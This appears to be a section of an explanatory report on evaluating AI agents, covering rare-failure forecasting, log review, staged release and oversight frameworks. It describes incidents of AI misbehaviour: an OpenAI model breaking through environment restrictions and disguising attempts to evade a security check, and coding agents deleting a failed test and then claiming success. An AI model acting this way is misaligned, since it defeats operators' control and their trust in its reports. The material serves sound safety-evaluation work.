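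The same idea works for a model's answers to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts for one thousandth as much in the estimate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, though it needs access to the model's weights. Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. When Phi-4 was asked a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, that chance was estimated at about 1 in a million. Among 25 paraphrases of the question, the highest chance was 19%.

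*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare failure occurs by breaking it into more common steps. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 30% of those produce an extremely long one, then the chance of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. Each step is common enough to measure. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, which other testers can reproduce to compare models. The researchers explicitly don't treat the results as rates in deployment.

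Testers can also extrapolate to failures they haven't seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each prompt's probability p of producing a harmful output. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, this score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten. The forecast for the worst 1 in 10,000 is then about 0.2%, and for the worst 1 in 100,000 about 1.7%.

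In tests on dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers.

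Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer and used 30% of their prompts to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was a much easier test because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the prompts were paraphrases of the same 309 questions. A random split would put versions of almost every question in both sets.

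Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If they do, the method can roughly forecast how often a rare failure will occur. The forecast is not an upper bound, since about a third of the forecasts were too low, and it can't rule out a failure. The shop could use the forecast to decide whether a refund cap is urgent, but not to justify removing one.

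### What logs reveal

A score shows that one configuration is worse than another, but often not why. In the AISI experiment, a goal conflict had an especially large effect on the newest Claude models when an employee asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. Researchers read the records and found that the models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. The scoring counted this as unsanctioned behaviour, but the models may simply have been cautious, so the large effect is weak evidence of hidden aims.

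Logs also show whether an agent noticed a danger. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tests agents on risky add-ons written by third parties. GPT-5.4 carried out the risky step without noticing the danger in 16.73% of cases, compared with 48.67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's command-line tool. A warning might help an agent that doesn't notice the danger, but an agent that notices it and continues needs a control that blocks the action.

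Even a successful run can be unacceptable. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that project maintainers would reject half the solutions that pass the programming benchmark SWE-Bench. They also point out that an agent gets the same score whether it fails through a small typing error or by deleting a whole branch of a project's code. For the shop, a wrong refund of $5,000 should count as a worse failure than one of $5.

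They recommend deciding beforehand what the logs will be used to establish. If the concern is a rare disaster, the search should flag anything suspicious, because people can check a few false alarms by hand. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often the search misses a failure or flags a harmless action.

### How far the evidence on loss of control extends

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviours that could leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of its authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered it fully, and whether its results would hold in real deployment (external validity). None of the 19 achieved high external validity.

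The review calls loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a low probability. Artificial test settings are a major reason for the rating, so better studies could strengthen or weaken the case.

The ratings involve judgement. The rating for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible", but stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and later evidence that models recognise tests makes this rating look out of date.

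Some of the gap may be impossible to close, because nobody can responsibly give a model a real chance to copy itself across the internet to see what it does. For such behaviours, Uuk and colleagues argue that the lack of realistic evidence may reflect what researchers can safely test rather than what models can do. Varying the conditions in a simulation would still show what makes the behaviour more likely there, but not how often it would occur in deployment.

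### Stating the scope of a result

Readers need to know the conditions of a test to judge how widely its result applies, but public reports usually leave some of them out. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The audit draws on existing databases, so some of the missing details may be published elsewhere.

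The evaluation cards record information about the benchmark, the model and the test run together. The framework behind them covers how a test is designed, prepared, run, maintained and published. Each score can be traced to the exact subset of tasks and scoring rule that produced it, so a result on one part of a benchmark cannot be mistaken for a result on the whole.

Testers who vary conditions should also report the factors and their levels, which combinations they ran, and whether they chose those combinations at random, oversampled risky ones or searched for failures. They should give the number of configurations separately from the number of conversations, and state whether they mean the result as a rate, a comparison, a bound or evidence of absence.

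The shop might report that version 3 of its agent gave wrong refunds in 4% of conversations on average, across 12 configurations drawn at random from a published list, and that the rate could plausibly reach 17% in a new configuration from that list. It would also say that the tests did not include suppliers' agents or orders above $2,000, and that the result no longer applies once the model, tools or permissions change.

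## Testing the conclusion during and after release

The shop will know when someone replaces its agent's model or adds a tool. Other changes build up during use, so a test that ends before release can't include them. The agent may make an exception for one loyal customer, save it to memory as a general rule and apply it to everyone. The courier may redesign the tracking page that the agent reads. Customers may tell each other which complaints lead to a refund. Once the shop trusts the agent with a whole night's backlog of returns, it may take hundreds of actions in a row, far more than in any test conversation.

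### How small risks add up

Suppose each action carries a 0.1% chance of a serious failure. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 5% over 50 actions and 39% over 500. By the rule of three, a test with no failures in 3,000 separate actions puts the failure rate per action below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That result is still compatible with a failure in more than a third of 500-action runs.

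Actions in the same run are rarely independent, because they share instructions, files, memory and earlier mistakes. Failures may therefore cluster in certain runs. Suppose the agent meets an obstacle in one run out of ten, where it has a 1% chance of failing at each action, and never fails in the other nine. The average is still 0.1% per action, but only about 10% of 500-action runs contain a failure.

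A long run can also be riskier than the formula predicts if the failure rate rises along the way. If the rate is 0.1% per action for the first 100 actions and 0.5% for the next 400, perhaps because the agent has lost track of its instructions, about 88% of runs contain a failure. A test that stopped after 100 actions would not detect the increase. But a long run also gives the agent time to notice and repair its mistakes, which a test of single actions would miss.

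The safest approach is to test whole runs and count how many end badly. If 300 full runs produce no failure, the failure rate per run is below about 1%, at 95% confidence, however the actions within a run affect each other. Testing actions separately would take about as many actions as the 300 runs contain (150,000) to support the same claim, and would also require assuming that the actions fail independently, which is doubtful. The runs still have to be independent of each other, so they shouldn't share memory.

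### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI kept the model internal, limited its use and monitored it, but the model still behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to report results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required it to submit them to a public website. After about an hour, it got past the restrictions on its test environment and submitted the results to the website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked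 the attempt, it disguised what it was doing and wrote that it wanted to avoid the check. The conflicting instructions may partly explain why it submitted the results in the first case, but not why it broke through a restriction to do so.

Many controls on AI assistants judge one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had been more likely to forget them in long runs. A new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

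OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The case is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the new safeguards are good enough. OpenAI gives no counts, and the replayed incidents came from the same period of use that prompted the safeguards, so they were not an independent check. The model also doesn't repeat the same action in every replay. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that could have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but timed out before running. A rating based on what the command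 could have done might have been higher. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, so it needs to repeat the replays with the current version.

Outsiders learned of these failures only because OpenAI chose to describe them. In September 2026, the company published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will track, investigate and disclose such incidents.

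### Counting failures in ordinary work

After a wider release, a developer can also estimate how often known failures happen. In Zhang's study of real coding sessions, severe evasion of oversight and severely misleading claims of success each appeared in about 2% of the public sessions. For example, one agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

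The judge, a language model, counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. The team refined the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which may have made it miss some real ones. It could also still have raised false alarms, because it saw only the transcript and couldn't detect permission a user gave elsewhere. The team chose the two behaviours after reading sessions, so the figures don't add up to a total rate of misbehaviour.

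The sample limits the result more than the grading does. The 2% figure comes from almost 5,000 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection. Roughly 3,600 sessions from Transluce's own staff contained almost no severe cases. A company that applied the 2% figure to its own programmers could be wrong by a factor of 20 or more. The difference might come from the projects, the models or how closely people supervised the models. Zhang warns against comparing the models, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

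The same uncertainty affects estimates of the risk over many sessions. At 1.9% per session, a programmer who ran 50 independent sessions a month would have a 62% chance of at least one severe evasion. If the cases are instead concentrated in a few projects, most programmers will see none and a few will see many. A company can learn which pattern applies to its staff only by examining its own records.

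### When the model keeps learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model changed between updates. Developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so users get the model that the testers examined. A model with continual learning would change its weights while serving users, so after six months the test report would no longer describe the model in use.

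The essay imagines a coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Legitimate security researchers might teach it how to exploit software flaws. It might also learn that people who argue with a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. The same could happen at the shop. If 950 of every 1,000 customers who dispute a refusal are honest, an agent that learns from customer satisfaction will learn to give in, and the 50 cheats will get refunds too. No one has to attack the agent for this to happen. New learning could also overwrite the model's safety training, because both are stored in the same weights.

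The essay distinguishes this from memory, where a model looks up stored information and its weights don't change. The distinction matters for repairs, because operators can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But a frozen model with a memory can still drift away from its test results. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite work in which memories of particular incidents weakened an agent's safety behaviour. The essay therefore goes too far in treating a test of a frozen model as valid until the next version.

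A model that keeps learning may learn from continuous testing how to pass the tests. Testers could avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it, but the result would describe the model on only one day. The essay suggests limits on how far a model may drift before retesting, logs of what it has learned, and separate components for safety behaviour and new learning. It also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. None of these methods is mature. A drift limit, for example, needs a good measure of drift, and a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour.

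According to the essay, frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale and may not for some time. Its argument supports preparing new kinds of tests, but it does not show that today's pre-release tests are useless.

### A procedure for staged release

A developer can use release to test its conclusion. Before release, it writes down a forecast, the scope of its claim and the result that would make it stop. It then gives the system to a small group of users, ideally chosen at random. If the shop starts with its most loyal customers, it will learn little about how the system handles the people who push hardest for refunds.

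Suppose the shop forecasts wrong refunds in 4% of conversations. It expects two thirds of requests to be clear, with a 1% failure rate, and one third to be ambiguous, with a 10% failure rate. In the first 1,000 conversations, chance alone would usually put the observed rate between 2.8% and 5.2%. The shop finds 62 wrong refunds, or 6.2%. To see what went wrong with the forecast, it sorts them by context:

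| | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 7 wrong of 667 | 33 wrong of 333 | 40 |
| If only the mix changed | 4 wrong of 422 | 58 wrong of 578 | 62 |
| If the agent did worse | 7 wrong of 667 | 55 wrong of 333 | 62 |

In the second row, the agent fails about as often as expected in each context, but customers have sent more ambiguous requests. The shop can correct the forecast by reweighting and then decide whether it can accept a 6.2% failure rate. In the third row, the failure rate on ambiguous requests has risen to 16.5%, so the shop has to look for a cause and test again. The comparison works only if the shop grades conversations the same way before and after release, as in deployment simulation.

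The shop should also decide in advance how often to look at the results. If it checks the running total ten times and stops whenever the difference would be significant at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of stopping even if there is no real difference. That may be acceptable, since a false alarm only causes a delay. The shop should require stronger evidence before expanding the release.

Once the system is in wider use, certain changes should trigger new tests. The shop could agree on a list like this one:

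| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Everything, because any failure rate may have changed |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | The agent with the change in place, including combinations with its existing tools and permissions |
| Tasks become longer or memory lasts longer | Whole runs of the new length, starting with a realistic memory |
| A new group of customers arrives | Conversations with people from that group |
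| Failures exceed the forecast range | The contexts in which the rate has risen |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs | The same situation and several variations of it |

The variations matter because an agent can learn to handle one past incident and still fail in a slightly different one. Even a good set of tests built from incidents covers only problems that someone has noticed, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

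These measures help only if someone can stop the system. Bengio and colleagues recommend shutdown controls that the agent can't tamper with, and monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports. Operators should be able to slow the agent down, pause it or isolate it before shutting it down completely. They should also be able to undo its actions where possible and return its memory to an earlier state. If the shop went back to its old model but kept the memory, the false rule about refunds would still be there.

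### What official frameworks ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed commitments. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this another way. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed this meant only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models.

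Companies that sign the Code commit to tests with external validity. Among other things, the tests must match how the companies expect people to use the model, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Companies must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. After release, they must monitor the model, including in their own products, and give independent evaluators free access to it and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

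The Code's triggers for a new assessment are similar to the shop's and include further training, new tools, more computation at run time, changes in use, serious incidents and near misses. The company must finish the assessment before releasing a deliberate change. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

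These are substantial commitments, but the Code sets no numerical standard for how well a test must predict behaviour in use. It also covers only model providers, not those who build systems with their models, so the shop would have to set its own rules.

ARIA, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests finished applications and imposes no duties on companies. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each application went through up to three kinds of test. These were model testing with a fixed set of prompts, red teaming, and field testing, in which people use the application as they might in ordinary life. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

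| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The travel planner and the TV guide looked safer when tested with fixed prompts than when people used them, while the meal planner looked riskier. Therefore, no single correction would convert a model-testing score into a field-testing score. The exact numbers deserve little weight, though, because model testing used only three to eight prompts per task. The scores also combine different measures. The TV guide scored higher in field testing than in red teaming because of users' own ratings, but on the trained annotators' ratings alone, its red-teaming score was slightly higher.

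ARIA's field tests use recruited people, set instructions and harmless topics, so they can't replace monitoring after release, but they are a clear improvement on testing the model alone. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations. According to UMBC (2026), NIST has also asked for comments on a draft framework for designing tests around the risks and aims of a particular system, such as an agent.

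The Singapore companion report gives non-binding advice from an international group of experts. Bengio and colleagues want the criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent to depend on its autonomy, its abilities and how sensitive its work is. They want approval reassessed throughout the agent's use, and their advice on memory and drift goes beyond what most pre-release tests cover. They acknowledge that testing and releasing agents have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life.

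### When staged release is the wrong test

Staged release exposes people to the harms that it measures. A group large enough to have a 95% chance of revealing a failure will contain about three such failures on average, however rare the failure is. If the failure happens once in 1,000 conversations, for example, the developer needs about 3,000 conversations. Three failures are acceptable if each is a wrong refund, but not if each is a death caused by a medical chatbot.

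For tolerable and reversible harms, a staged release should be compared with releasing the system to everyone at once. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month and takes a week to notice and stop a failure that happens once in 1,000 conversations. With a full release, the failure would affect about 23 more customers in the week after it first occurred. With 1% of the traffic, the expected number is 0.23. Staging greatly reduces how many failures follow the first before the developer can react, though it doesn't prevent the first.

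This defence fails when a single event could be catastrophic or impossible to reverse, such as giving someone decisive help with a biological weapon. Even a harmless disclosure can be impossible to take back. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission to the public benchmark, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Downloadable weights can't be taken back after release either. A developer can first offer the model through its own service, but that tests it only with its safeguards intact.

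Slow harms need a different design, because a two-week release could reveal that a chatbot gives wrong opening hours, but not that it makes some people more isolated over a year. For effects on mental health, Bengio and colleagues call for real-world trials with a cautious, gradual rollout, as in medicine. Such trials would need informed participants, a comparison group and long follow-up. Staged release is also a poor test when the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part, or when a model might behave well until it detects that the trial has ended.

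The first stage may also need to come before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for developers, therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees during development. OpenAI's safeguards now begin with containment during research, before internal use. When the possible harms are irreversible, the developer has to base the decision to go ahead on contained tests and on limits that hold even if the model misbehaves. If those can't support the decision, the developer shouldn't use a small release as a further test.
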